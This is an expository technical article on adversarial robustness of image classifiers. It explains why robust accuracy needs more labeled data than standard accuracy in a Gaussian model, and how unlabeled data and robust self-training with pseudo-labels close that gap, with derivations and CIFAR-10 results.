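# Why unlabeled data can replace labels in adversarially robust learning

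## Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and the number of examples each needs

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Machine learning builds classifiers from examples, and good classifiers make few mistakes on new inputs of the same kind. But in 2013 researchers reported that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network give a wrong label with high confidence. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. A classifier is adversarially robust if its label stays correct under every such change up to a given size.

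A classifier's standard error is the probability that it mislabels an unperturbed input (this is unrelated to the term "standard error" in statistics). Its robust error is the probability that some allowed perturbation of the input makes it give a wrong label. Usually, an adversary may change each coordinate of the input by at most ε, the perturbation radius. In an image, a coordinate is the brightness of one pixel in one color, and a common choice of ε is 8 steps on a scale of 255. Robust error can never be lower than standard error, because the adversary may also leave the input unchanged.

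The main method for lowering robust error is adversarial training. At each step, it searches for the perturbation within the radius that raises the model's loss most, then adjusts the model to do better on the perturbed input. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the network classified nearly all of its training images correctly but only 47% of new images. Without an attack, its accuracy on new images was about 87%. The network could be robust on the images it was trained on, but that robustness didn't carry over to new ones, which is usually a sign of too little data. The same group also trained networks on growing portions of SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and found that standard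 accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

A learner's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) uses the term "sample complexity gap" for the difference between the number needed for robust accuracy and for the same level of standard accuracy. Whether this gap is a practical obstacle depends on what an example costs. A labeled example is an input with its true label, and an unlabeled example is the input alone. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) points out that anyone can collect unlabeled images from the web, while labels require hiring people.

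Self-training is an old way of using both labeled and unlabeled data. A learner first trains a base classifier on the labeled examples with standard training, then uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the unlabeled inputs. The learner then trains again on the labeled and pseudo-labeled examples together. If this last step is robust training, the procedure is called robust self-training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the additional examples needed for robustness can all be unlabeled in a model simple enough to work through by hand. Uesato and colleagues independently reached much the same conclusion, as did Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. All three groups used the same model that Schmidt and colleagues had used to prove that robust accuracy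 can require more examples than standard accuracy.

### The Gaussian model

The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, each with probability one half. An input x is a list of d numbers. Given the label, x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ, and its coordinates are independent, each with variance σ². The data form two round clouds, one around μ and one around −μ. The learner does not know μ at the start, and it needs labels to tell which cloud belongs to which class.

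Carmon and colleagues fix the scale by two equations:

‖μ‖² = d  and  σ = (n₀d)^(1/4).

Here ‖μ‖ is the Euclidean length of μ. The first equation makes the coordinates of μ about 1 in size on average. The second introduces n₀, the base sample size, which sets how noisy the data are. The interesting case is when d is much larger than n₀. A single coordinate is then nearly useless for telling the classes apart, because the noise, of size σ, is much larger than the signal of about 1. But there are so many coordinates that together they separate the classes almost perfectly.

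A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and outputs the sign of θᵀx. The natural way to choose θ from n labeled examples is to flip the inputs of the negative class and average:

θ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

Each term yᵢxᵢ is μ plus noise, whatever the label, so the average is μ plus noise of variance σ²/n in each coordinate. With more labels, the direction of θ gets closer to that of μ, which gives the lowest possible standard error.

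### Error formulas for a linear classifier

The classifier θ is right about an example when the score y·θᵀx is positive. In the Gaussian model that score is itself a normal variable, with mean μᵀθ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, so that Q(0) is one half, Q(1) is about 16% and Q(3.09) is about 0.1%. Then

standard error = Q( μᵀθ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

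The quantity in the brackets is the signal ratio. It depends only on the noise level and the angle between θ and μ, so rescaling θ doesn't change it.

Now let an adversary add a perturbation ν to x, with no coordinate of ν larger than ε in absolute value. The score changes by y·θᵀν, which is a sum with one term per coordinate. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so nothing the adversary spends on one coordinate reduces what is left for another. The worst attack therefore makes every term as negative as it can be: it moves coordinate i by the full ε, against the sign of yθᵢ. The total loss of score is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, written ε‖θ‖₁. Hence

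robust error = Q( μᵀθ / (σ‖θ‖) − ε‖θ‖₁ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

The second term is the effect of the attack, and it can be large even though the perturbation is tiny compared with the noise. If the perturbation moved each coordinate by ε in a random direction, most of the changes to the score would cancel, and the total would be about ε‖θ‖. The adversary instead chooses the directions so that all the changes add up, which gives ε‖θ‖₁. This is up to √d times larger, because ‖θ‖₁ ≤ √d‖θ‖, with equality when all the weights have the same magnitude. For weights that look like draws from a normal distribution, ‖θ‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖θ‖.

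The dependence on coordinates comes from limiting how far the adversary can move each coordinate. If the limit is instead on the total Euclidean distance, ε, the same calculation shows that an attack reduces the margin by ε/σ standard deviations for every θ, so the classifier with the best standard error is also the most robust. With a limit per coordinate, these can be different classifiers. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) compares two problems with σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d. In the first, the mean vector has all its length, 6, in a single coordinate. In the second, the same length is spread evenly over all d coordinates. The best standard error is about one in a billion for both. When d is large, an attack hardly changes the best error in the first problem. In the second, the adversary can center both clouds on the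 origin, so no classifier does better than a coin flip.

In the setting of Carmon and colleagues ε is at most ½ while the coordinates of μ are about 1 in size, so the adversary cannot wipe out the signal. Replacing ‖θ‖₁ by its upper limit √d‖θ‖ gives

robust error ≤ Q( signal ratio − ε√d/σ ).

The attack now lowers a classifier's signal ratio by at most a fixed amount, so the classifier is robust if its ratio is well above that amount. In this model, a classifier with high enough standard accuracy is therefore also robust. The difficulty is estimating μ well enough to reach that accuracy.

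### The gap

How fast does the signal ratio of the averaging classifier grow with n? The product μᵀθ is close to d, and ‖θ‖² is close to d(1 + σ²/n), the second part being accumulated noise. So

signal ratio ≈ (√d/σ) / √(1 + σ²/n).

While n is much smaller than σ², this is nearly √(n/n₀). That explains the name of n₀: with n₀ labels the signal ratio is about 1 and the standard error about 16%. For robustness the ratio must exceed a cost of up to ε√d/σ, which equals ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). Setting √(n/n₀) equal to this and solving for n gives

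n ≈ ε²√(n₀d).

For fixed ε and n₀, the number of labels needed for standard accuracy does not grow with the dimension d, while the number needed for robust accuracy grows as √d. More precisely, Carmon and colleagues prove that if ε²√(d/n₀) is large enough, n₀ labels suffice for an expected standard error of at most one third, and 4ε²√(n₀d) labels suffice for an expected robust error of at most 0.1%.

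The analysis so far covers one learning rule, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other rule does much better. Their theorem applies to every learning rule, linear or not, even with unlimited computing power. In the scaling used here, if n is at most ε²√(n₀d)/(8 log d), where log is the natural logarithm, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that gives every input the same label has robust error ½, so a learner with that little data does essentially no better. The sufficient and necessary numbers of examples agree up to a constant and a factor of log d.

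The lower bound comes from limits on what the learner can know about μ. The argument treats μ as random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution. After n labeled examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is a shrunken version of the average θ, and with few examples all of its coordinates are small. If they are all below ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the estimate from inputs of the positive class and add it to inputs of the negative class. Given only the learner's data, both classes then have the same distribution, centered at the origin, so any classifier learned from that data is wrong half the time. The factor log d appears because even the largest of the d coordinates must be below ε. The perturbation depends only on the training examples and the input's class, so the same one defeats every learner that saw those examples.

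### A worked example

With d = 10⁶ coordinates, a base sample size of n₀ = 10 and a perturbation radius of ε = 0.25, σ is about 56. The adversary can therefore move each coordinate by at most ε, which is less than half a percent of its random variation. A learner who knew μ exactly would have a signal ratio of 17.8 and a robust error below 10⁻⁴⁰, so robust classifiers exist in this setting and the only problem is finding one.

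With ten labels, the averaging classifier has a signal ratio of 1.00 and therefore a standard error of about 16%. Nearly all of θ is noise, so its weights are roughly normally distributed and ‖θ‖₁ is about 0.8√d‖θ‖. The attack lowers the signal ratio by 3.55, which makes the robust error Q(1.00 − 3.55), or 99.5%, far worse than that of a classifier that ignores its input.

Guaranteeing a robust error of 0.1% from the inequality ‖θ‖₁ ≤ √d‖θ‖ requires a signal ratio of 4.45 + 3.09 = 7.54, which takes about 690 labels. That estimate is somewhat pessimistic because the weights still look roughly normal at that sample size, and about 510 labels are enough with the actual value of ‖θ‖₁. Both figures are dozens of times the number of labels that gave the learner useful standard accuracy.

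At this size, the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues evaluates to 198/(8 × 13.8), or about 2 examples, so it places no limit on a learner with ten. The bound is this weak because its proof requires the adversary to be able to erase even the largest coordinate of the learner's best estimate of μ. After ten labels, a typical coordinate of that estimate is 0.056, far below the radius, but the largest of the million is about 0.275, just above it. The proof doesn't use the fact that the adversary can still erase all but about eight coordinates.

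*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) closes this gap. For the same random μ, it derives the exact lowest robust error that any learning rule can achieve from n labeled examples, including cases where some signal survives the attack but is too weak to distinguish from the noise. For the example with ten labels, the formula gives a lowest possible robust error of almost exactly 50%, so the eight surviving coordinates are practically useless. The table compares the approximate label counts, with μ drawn at random as in the lower bounds.

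| | Labels for 16% error | Labels for 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, averaging classifier | 10 | 100 |
| Robust error, averaging classifier | 220 | 510 |
| Robust error, best possible learner | 130 | 410 |

For standard error, the averaging classifier is the best possible learner under this assumption, so the first and last rows can be compared directly. The gap between the number of examples needed for standard and robust accuracy holds for every learner, and is a factor of 13 at the looser target and about 4 at the stricter one. These factors are modest for a million dimensions, and the averaging classifier's own factors slightly overstate the gap. But the gap grows with d, because multiplying d by 100, with n₀ and ε unchanged, multiplies ε²√(n₀d) by ten and doesn't change the ten labels needed for 16% standard error.

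### How far the gap extends

Both lower bounds are averages over a random μ. They show that no learner can be robust for most mean vectors with fewer examples, but a learner with advance knowledge of μ could be. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that building more prior information into a model might help make it robust with limited data. Dan and colleagues note that both proofs depend on the random μ, and they use a worst-case analysis instead. They measure a problem's difficulty by a number r, defined so that the lowest robust error achievable with knowledge of μ is Q(r/2). Across all problems with the same r, the best learner's worst-case excess over that minimum shrinks roughly as e^(−r²/8)·d/n.

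Their analysis also shows that the averaging classifier does not converge to the most robust classifier, even with unlimited data. It converges to μ, while the most robust classifier subtracts ε from the size of each coordinate of μ and ignores coordinates smaller than ε, because the adversary can reverse their contribution. In the worked example, about a fifth of the coordinates are that small, but the difference has no practical effect because both classifiers have negligible robust error. For weaker signals, the averaging classifier's robust error levels off above the optimum however many labels it gets.

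The number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the distribution of the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1 and leans only slightly toward the value typical of its class. One example is again enough for good standard accuracy, and linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples to be robust. But if a learner first rounds every coordinate of the input to the nearer of +1 and −1, this undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and a single labeled example is enough for robust accuracy too. They saw the same effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white, where a built-in rounding step sharply reduced the data needed for robustness. It made no significant difference on the color photographs of CIFAR-10. A gap in the Gaussian model therefore doesn't prove that there is a gap for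 every kind of data, and guarantees that hold for all distributions take a different form.

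## Why stability under perturbation can be learned without labels

A robust classifier has to give an input the right label and keep giving that label when an adversary perturbs the input. Checking whether the label is right requires knowing the true one, but checking whether it changes requires only the input and the classifier. Carmon and colleagues name this as one of the two observations that motivated their work. An inequality that holds for every classifier and data distribution makes the idea precise.

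### Splitting robust error in two

Let f be a classifier, x an input with true label y, and x′ a version of x that the adversary has perturbed within the allowed radius. If f(x′) is wrong, then either f(x) was already wrong, or f(x) was right and the perturbation changed the prediction. Write 1[A] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement A is true and 0 when it is false. Then

1[f(x′) ≠ y] ≤ 1[f(x) ≠ y] + 1[f(x′) ≠ f(x)].

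Now let the adversary pick the worst x′ for each x, and average over the data. The left side becomes the robust error. The first term on the right does not involve x′, so it becomes the standard error. The second becomes the stability loss, which is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the prediction, whatever the true label. Hence

robust error ≤ standard error + stability loss.

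The true label y appears only in the standard error, not in the stability loss. For a linear classifier with weights θ, an attack moves the score θᵀx by at most ε‖θ‖₁, so the prediction can change only if the score is within ε‖θ‖₁ of zero. A learner with many unlabeled inputs can estimate the stability loss as the fraction of them whose scores fall in that range.

Zhai and colleagues build their first theorem on this inequality. It concerns a family F of classifiers and n labeled examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples, a classifier f in F satisfies

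robust error ≤ stability loss + training error + Rad(F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The training error is the share of the n examples that f mislabels. Rad(F) is the Rademacher complexity of the family, a measure of how well its members can fit labels chosen by coin flips. The last three terms sum to a textbook upper bound on standard error, and substituting that bound into the inequality above gives the theorem.

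Uesato and colleagues derive the same inequality, calling its two terms "classification loss" and "smoothness loss", and compare their sizes. For a CIFAR-10 network much like that of Schmidt and colleagues, with 87% standard and 46% robust accuracy, standard error accounts for only 13 of the 54 percentage points of robust error. The other 41 come from images that the network labels correctly until the adversary changes them. If most of the error comes from instability, most of the benefit of more data should come from reducing instability, which doesn't require labels.

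### How loose the bound is

Both groups had a predecessor. Earlier in 2019 Zhang, Xing and colleagues, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), split robust error into two parts with an exact equality:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that f labels x correctly and some allowed perturbation changes the prediction. It depends on the labels because it counts only inputs that f labels correctly. Replacing it with the stability loss removes that dependence but counts inputs that f misclassifies and whose prediction is unstable twice, once as errors and once as unstable.

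The double counting can't exceed the standard error, so for the CIFAR-10 network the bound is between 54%, the true robust error, and 67%. If f gives two different labels near x, at least one of them is wrong, so the robust error is at least as large as the stability loss. A low stability loss is therefore necessary for robustness as well as helpful. The robust error is also at least as large as the standard error, and since the bound is the sum of the standard error and the stability loss, it is never more than twice the robust error.

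The bound can still be useless for inaccurate classifiers. In the worked example of the Gaussian model, the averaging classifier trained on ten labels has a standard error of 16% and a robust error of 99.5%. Its stability loss is also about 99.5%, so the two terms of the bound add up to 115%, which is higher than any possible error rate.

The double counting also affects training. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that penalizing every change of prediction also holds wrong predictions in place. One remedy is to treat misclassified examples separately, but this requires knowing which ones they are. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, instead weight the instability at each x by the probability that the prediction there is right. With exact probabilities, this weighted term equals the boundary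 error, so nothing is counted twice. But those probabilities depend on the labels, so Yang and colleagues have to estimate them with a second network trained on the labeled data.

### What labels still have to do

A classifier that gives every input the same label has zero stability loss, so training must also minimize the standard error to rule out such solutions. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which these two terms conflict. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between consecutive intervals of length ε. The perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 100%, because an adversary can always move an input into a neighboring interval. The constant classifier has standard and robust errors of 50%, and no classifier has a lower robust error. More data, labeled or unlabeled, cannot make both terms small in this example.

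Even when both terms can be small, the stability loss doesn't distinguish a classifier from its opposite. In the Gaussian model, the weight vectors μ and −μ give scores of the same size for every input, so they have the same stability loss. In the worked example, this loss is practically zero for both, while the standard error is practically zero for μ and practically 100% for −μ.

### The missing guarantee for finite data

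The stability loss in Zhai and colleagues' theorem is an average over the distribution of inputs, but a learner has only a finite set of unlabeled inputs, and a classifier that is stable on those may be unstable on new ones. The theorem bounds the gap between sample and distribution for standard error, through Rad(F) and the last term, but not for the stability loss.

The gap can be large in practice, as Schmidt and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10. When Zhai and colleagues adversarially trained a network on all 50,000 labeled images, an attack lowered its accuracy by about 3 points on those images and by 35 points on new ones, so having all the labels did not make the network equally stable on both.

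A complete theorem needs a second complexity term, computed for the stability losses of the classifiers in F instead of for the classifiers themselves. *MaxMatch* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines such a term, the unsupervised Rademacher complexity. Its bound has one part measured on labeled data and another on unlabeled data. But the paper is mainly about standard accuracy with few labels, and its training method checks only a finite set of randomly transformed copies of each image, which is much easier than searching all the perturbations within a radius.

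The amount of unlabeled data needed depends on the family of classifiers. For linear classifiers, the inputs with an unstable prediction form a slab around the decision boundary, and slabs are hardly more complex than linear classifiers. The standard guarantee then has an error of roughly √(d/m) for m unlabeled inputs in d dimensions. In the worked example, which has a million dimensions, a useful guarantee would require well over a million inputs. For some other families, the second complexity can be large even when Rad(F) is small. Zhai and colleagues' theorem only moves this problem into the stability loss, although they suggest that unlabeled data mitigates it. In the general theory of *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022), unlabeled examples don't reduce the total amount of data either, because a learner needs as many of them as a fully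 supervised method would need labeled ones.

So the decomposition shows which part of the problem needs labels, but not how many unlabeled inputs the other part needs.

### Training on the stability loss

The most direct way to use the decomposition is to minimize both terms at once, the first on labeled data and the second on all the data. A count of changed predictions gives no gradient for training, so a smooth measure has to replace it. A neural network outputs a probability for each class, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two such sets of probabilities differ. For each unlabeled x, the learner searches within the radius for the x′ whose output differs most from the output at x, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference, using the output at x as the target in place of a true label.

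Before this technique was used for robustness, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* to improve standard accuracy when labels are few. They developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). A rough search for x′ is enough for that purpose, and they found that a single approximate step worked well. They also limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation rather than the change in each coordinate.

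In 2019 three groups adapted the technique to adversarial robustness:

- Uesato and colleagues call their version unsupervised adversarial training with online targets. It searches for x′ in ten steps. At x itself the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient there is zero and gives the search no direction. They therefore attack the class that the network considers most likely at x, and use the divergence only to update the network.
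- Zhai and colleagues use the most likely class as the target for training too. At every step the current network labels the unlabeled inputs, and the learner trains it to give those labels under attack. The labeled examples go through ordinary adversarial training, and a weight λ sets how much the unlabeled ones count.
- Carmon and colleagues tested a version they call rVAT. It uses an ordinary classification loss on the labeled data and the divergence on all the data, with an optional penalty on outputs that spread their probability over many classes.

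In all three, the targets change during training because they depend on the network's own predictions at x. This makes the constant classifier a practical danger. Uesato and colleagues normally compute the target with a frozen copy of the network, so that an update moves the output at x′ toward the target without changing the target. When they let updates change the target too, the network learned to give every class the same probability on the unlabeled images. This output is perfectly stable, but accuracy on new images was close to random even without an attack. They caution that they examined this less carefully than their main results and that it may be specific to their setup.

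Robust self-training avoids the danger by using fixed targets, the pseudo-labels of a base classifier b that does not change. The argument for the decomposition still works if b(x) replaces f(x), and gives

robust error of f ≤ standard error of b + probability that some allowed x′ has f(x′) ≠ b(x).

The first term is now a constant, fixed before robust training begins. The second still needs no true labels, but a constant classifier no longer makes it small. With ten equally common pseudo-labels, such a classifier would disagree with b on 90% of inputs. Uesato and colleagues describe the result of minimizing the second term as a smoothed version of the base classifier. However, f inherits b's mistakes, whereas a network with moving targets could in principle correct its own.

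### Results with moving targets

Zhai and colleagues kept the labels of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and removed those of the other 40,000. Adversarial training on the labeled images alone gave a robust accuracy of 37.5% on new images. Adding the unlabeled images with λ = 0.3 raised it to 42.5%, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with all 50,000 labels. Smaller values of λ helped less, and above 0.5 training hardly converged. With only 5,000 labels, adding unlabeled images raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 33.5%. The tests used the same 7-step attack as training, and stronger attacks would probably lower all of these figures.

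The decomposition shows that the gain came from stability. Standard accuracy barely changed, from 73.8% to 73.4%, but among the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, the share it still classified correctly under attack rose from 50.8% to 57.9%. With all 50,000 labels, that share was 58.5%. By this measure, the unlabeled images supplied nearly all the stability that labeled ones would have. Most of the remaining gap was in standard accuracy, which was 85.4% with all the labels.

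The result depends on a thorough search for x′. When Zhai and colleagues trained with one-step attacks instead of 7-step ones, robust accuracy fell to about 2%, although standard accuracy rose to 78.6%. A weak search misses most of the perturbations that change the prediction, so the network becomes stable only against the few it finds. Uesato and colleagues saw a milder effect. They used 4,000 labels with 32,000 unlabeled images on CIFAR-10, and 1,000 labels with 60,000 unlabeled images on SVHN. Compared with training without the unlabeled images, their ten-step method improved robust accuracy by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.9 on SVHN. It beat a one-step version of virtual adversarial training by only 6.4 and 1.6 points, so the one-step version was still better than using no unlabeled data. The results may differ because Zhai and colleagues also weakened the attack on the labeled images.

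Carmon and colleagues made the most direct comparison of moving and fixed targets, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 500,000 unlabeled images from a larger collection. The table gives their results against a 40-step attack with ε = 8/255. The penalty is the entropy penalty, which discourages spread-out outputs.

| Network | Training | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Labeled images only | 52.1% | 81.3% |
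| Small | rVAT, no penalty | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| Small | rVAT, penalty weight 0.1 | 52.9% | 77.9% |
| Small | rVAT, penalty weight 0.6 | 43.4% | 60.0% |
| Small | rVAT, penalty weight 3 | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| Large | Labeled images only | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Large | rVAT, no penalty | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| Large | Fixed pseudo-labels | 62.5% | 89.7% |

On the large network, half a million unlabeled images improved robust accuracy by about one point with moving targets (rVAT) and by seven with fixed ones. The labeled-only baseline is a slightly larger network that Zhang and colleagues released. When Carmon and colleagues tried to reproduce that baseline at the same size as the other two networks, they reached 54.1%, so the benefit of rVAT may be closer to two points.

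The penalty was meant to prevent the collapse to uniform outputs, but it made the results steadily worse. It rewards confidence in any class, right or wrong, so a network that confidently gives every image the same label would satisfy both the penalty and the stability loss. Such a network would have a standard accuracy of 10% on ten equally common classes, and the observed 19.1% is not far from that. Neither freezing the target, as Uesato and colleagues do, nor changing the weight of the unlabeled data affected the small network's final performance.

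Carmon and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fixed pseudo-labels worked better. The pseudo-labels were already quite accurate, so they gave the network a good direct signal. And a network in robust training never becomes very accurate on unperturbed images, so its own predictions are poor targets. Both reasons depend on which classifier labels x more accurately. Their base classifier, which had only standard training, was right on 96.0% of new CIFAR-10 images, while the large rVAT network ended at 83.2%.

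The advantage of fixed targets was less consistent when there were fewer labels, which made the base classifier weaker. With many unlabeled images, Uesato and colleagues found that fixed targets did clearly better than moving ones on CIFAR-10 but about the same on SVHN. The two did about equally well on both datasets when there were few unlabeled images. Combining the two losses worked better than using either alone.

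## How averaging pseudo-labeled points gives a robust classifier

Fixed pseudo-labels worked well on CIFAR-10, where the base classifier was right on 96% of new images. In the Gaussian model, a much less accurate base classifier is enough, and self-training is simple enough that its robust error can be calculated. Carmon and colleagues analyze a version that consists of two averages:

1. Average the n labeled examples to get the base classifier, θ_base = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.
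2. Give each of m unlabeled inputs the pseudo-label ỹᵢ, the sign of θ_baseᵀxᵢ.
3. Average the pseudo-labeled inputs to get the final classifier, θ_final = (1/m) Σ ỹᵢxᵢ.

The labeled examples influence the final classifier only through the pseudo-labels. Leaving them out of the second average loses little because m is much larger than n. It also simplifies the proof by keeping the base classifier independent of the inputs in that average.

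### The theorem

Carmon and colleagues prove that there is a universal constant r̃ with the following property. If ε²√(d/n₀) ≥ r̃ and the learner has at least n₀ labeled examples, then

m ≥ 288ε²√(n₀d)  implies  expected robust error ≤ 10⁻³.

With labeled examples alone, the corresponding figure is 4ε²√(n₀d). By these formulas, self-training needs about 72 times as many inputs but only n₀ labels. The factor of 72 is constant, while the saving in labels grows with the dimension d.

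The base classifier can be quite poor. In the worked example, it is almost always wrong under attack, but averaging the points it labels gives a robust classifier.

### Signal and noise in the final classifier

An unlabeled input is xᵢ = yᵢμ + zᵢ, where yᵢ is its true label, which the learner doesn't see, and zᵢ is noise. Multiplying by the pseudo-label and averaging gives

θ_final = γμ + δ,  with γ = (1/m) Σ ỹᵢyᵢ and δ = (1/m) Σ ỹᵢzᵢ.

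The product ỹᵢyᵢ is +1 for a correct pseudo-label and −1 for a wrong one, so the agreement factor γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. In the first term, each wrong pseudo-label cancels a correct one, which shortens the signal but leaves it pointing along μ. If γ stays above a fixed positive number while the averaged noise δ shrinks, the direction of θ_final approaches that of μ.

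The signal ratio μᵀθ/(σ‖θ‖) measures how close the two directions are, and its inverse square is easier to work with. Split θ_final into a part along μ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part comes entirely from δ, since γμ has none. By Pythagoras' theorem, and provided that μᵀθ_final is positive,

1/(signal ratio)² ≤ σ²/‖μ‖² + σ²‖δ‖² / ( ‖μ‖⁴ (γ + μᵀδ/‖μ‖²)² ).

The first term would remain even if the learner knew μ exactly. Bounding the second term requires showing that the noise δ is short, that it doesn't point strongly against μ, and that γ is not too small.

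### Separating the noise from the pseudo-labels

With true labels, δ would be normal with variance σ²/m in each coordinate, because the noise in an input is independent of its true label. But the base classifier computes pseudo-labels from the noisy input. It mislabels an input exactly when the noise pushes the input far enough in the wrong direction, so ỹᵢ and zᵢ are dependent and δ is not normal.

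Carmon and colleagues deal with this by rotating the coordinates so that the first axis points along θ_base. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so its coordinates are still independent and normal with variance σ² after the rotation. The pseudo-label is now the sign of the input's first coordinate. The noise in the other d − 1 coordinates is independent of the pseudo-label, and multiplying a normal variable with mean zero by an independent sign doesn't change its distribution. In those d − 1 directions, δ therefore has the same distribution as it would with true labels.

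In the remaining direction, the proof uses a bound that holds for any pseudo-labels at all. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of ỹᵢzᵢ⁽¹⁾ is at most the average of the squares of zᵢ⁽¹⁾, which is about σ². This bound doesn't shrink as m grows, and some of the noise along θ_base does in fact remain however many inputs the learner averages. But it adds at most about σ² to ‖δ‖², while the other directions together add about σ²d/m. As long as m is much smaller than d, the contribution from the first direction is minor. Allowing a factor of 2 for random variation gives

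‖δ‖² ≤ 2σ²(d + m)/m,

except with probability at most e^(−m/8) + e^(−(d−1)/8).

The same use of Cauchy–Schwarz shows that |μᵀδ| is at most √2σ‖μ‖, except with probability e^(−m/8). The bound on the signal ratio divides μᵀδ by ‖μ‖², so this term changes γ by at most √2(n₀/d)^(1/4), which goes to zero as d/n₀ grows.

### Showing that enough pseudo-labels are correct

With n₀ labels and a large d/n₀, the base classifier's standard error is typically 16%, and with high probability it is at most one third. Once the base classifier is fixed, each pseudo-label is wrong independently of the others, with probability equal to that standard error. The expected value of γ is then at least 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

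The proof only needs γ ≥ 1/6. γ is lower only if more than 5/12 of the pseudo-labels are wrong, which is at least 1/12 above the expected share. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded variables, limits the probability of this to e^(−2m/144) = e^(−m/72). For m = 1,500, that is about one in a billion.

### Substituting into the robust-error formula

Inserting the three bounds, with ‖μ‖² = d and σ² = √(n₀d), gives

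1/(signal ratio)² ≤ √(n₀/d) + 2n₀(1 + m/d) / ( m (1/6 − √2(n₀/d)^(1/4))² ).

When d/n₀ is large and m is much smaller than d, the right side is close to √(n₀/d) + 72n₀/m. Now set m = 288ε²√(n₀d). The second term becomes √(n₀/d)/(4ε²). The first term is no larger than that, because ε is at most ½. Their sum is therefore at most √(n₀/d)/(2ε²), so, apart from corrections that vanish as d/n₀ grows,

signal ratio ≥ √2·ε(d/n₀)^(1/4).

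An attack lowers the signal ratio by at most ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). The remaining ratio is at least (√2 − 1)ε(d/n₀)^(1/4), so the robust error is at most Q of this lower bound. The expected robust error also includes the small probability that one of the three bounds fails. Both terms go to zero as ε²√(d/n₀) grows, and r̃ is large enough to bring their sum below 10⁻³.

The proof in Carmon and colleagues' appendix has several slips, none of which affects the theorem. In the bound on the inverse square of the signal ratio, the squared bracket containing γ multiplies the noise term when it should divide it. The inequality signs are reversed in the condition on ‖δ‖² and the condition on the share of wrong pseudo-labels. A correction term contains n₀/d to the power −1/4, which would make the term grow with d. The power should be +1/4.

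The last slip is in the final step, which has an extra factor of 2 under the square root. With that factor, the guaranteed signal ratio would be ε(d/n₀)^(1/4), which equals the amount the attack can subtract from it, so the bound on robust error would be one half. The factor is there only to absorb the vanishing corrections, so a number close to 1 can replace it when d/n₀ is large. The proof of the supervised figure, 4ε²√(n₀d), has the same slip, and the same change fixes it.

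### Where the 288 comes from

The constant is the product 4 × 2 × 36. The 4 is the constant from the supervised result, and the 2 allows for random variation in ‖δ‖². The 36 comes from γ ≥ 1/6, because if the signal shrinks to a fraction γ of its length, the learner needs 1/γ² times as many inputs to keep the same signal-to-noise ratio.

Both added factors are larger than necessary. In high dimensions, ‖δ‖² hardly varies because it is a sum of many independent terms. With a million terms, its standard deviation is about 0.14% of its mean. The true γ is also far above 1/6. As d/n₀ grows, the standard error of a base classifier with n₀ labels approaches Q(1), so γ approaches 0.68 and 1/γ² approaches 2.15. Using these values reduces the constant from 288 to 4 × 2.15, or about 8.6, so the theorem would also be true with a constant of 9, though perhaps with a different r̃.

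Oymak and Gulcu (2020) support this with a sharper analysis in *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, which studies the same average of pseudo-labeled points for standard accuracy. They proved upper and lower bounds on the angle between θ_final and μ that meet as the dimension d goes to infinity with m/d fixed. Their formula includes the effect of the noise along θ_base, which Carmon and colleagues bound only crudely. Because the angle determines the signal ratio, the formula also applies to robust error.

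### The worked example with unlabeled data

In the worked example (d = 10⁶, n₀ = 10, ε = 0.25), ε²√(n₀d) is about 198, so the theorem's formula gives 288 × 198, or about 57,000 unlabeled inputs. This number is not a guarantee, because Carmon and colleagues never specify r̃ and the example may be too small for the theorem to apply.

The intermediate inequality in the proof suggests that it is. The correction √2(n₀/d)^(1/4) is 0.080 here, nearly half of 1/6. With 57,000 inputs, the inequality guarantees a signal ratio of only 4.38, less than the 4.45 that an attack can remove. It takes about 223,000 inputs for the inequality to guarantee a robust error of 0.1%.

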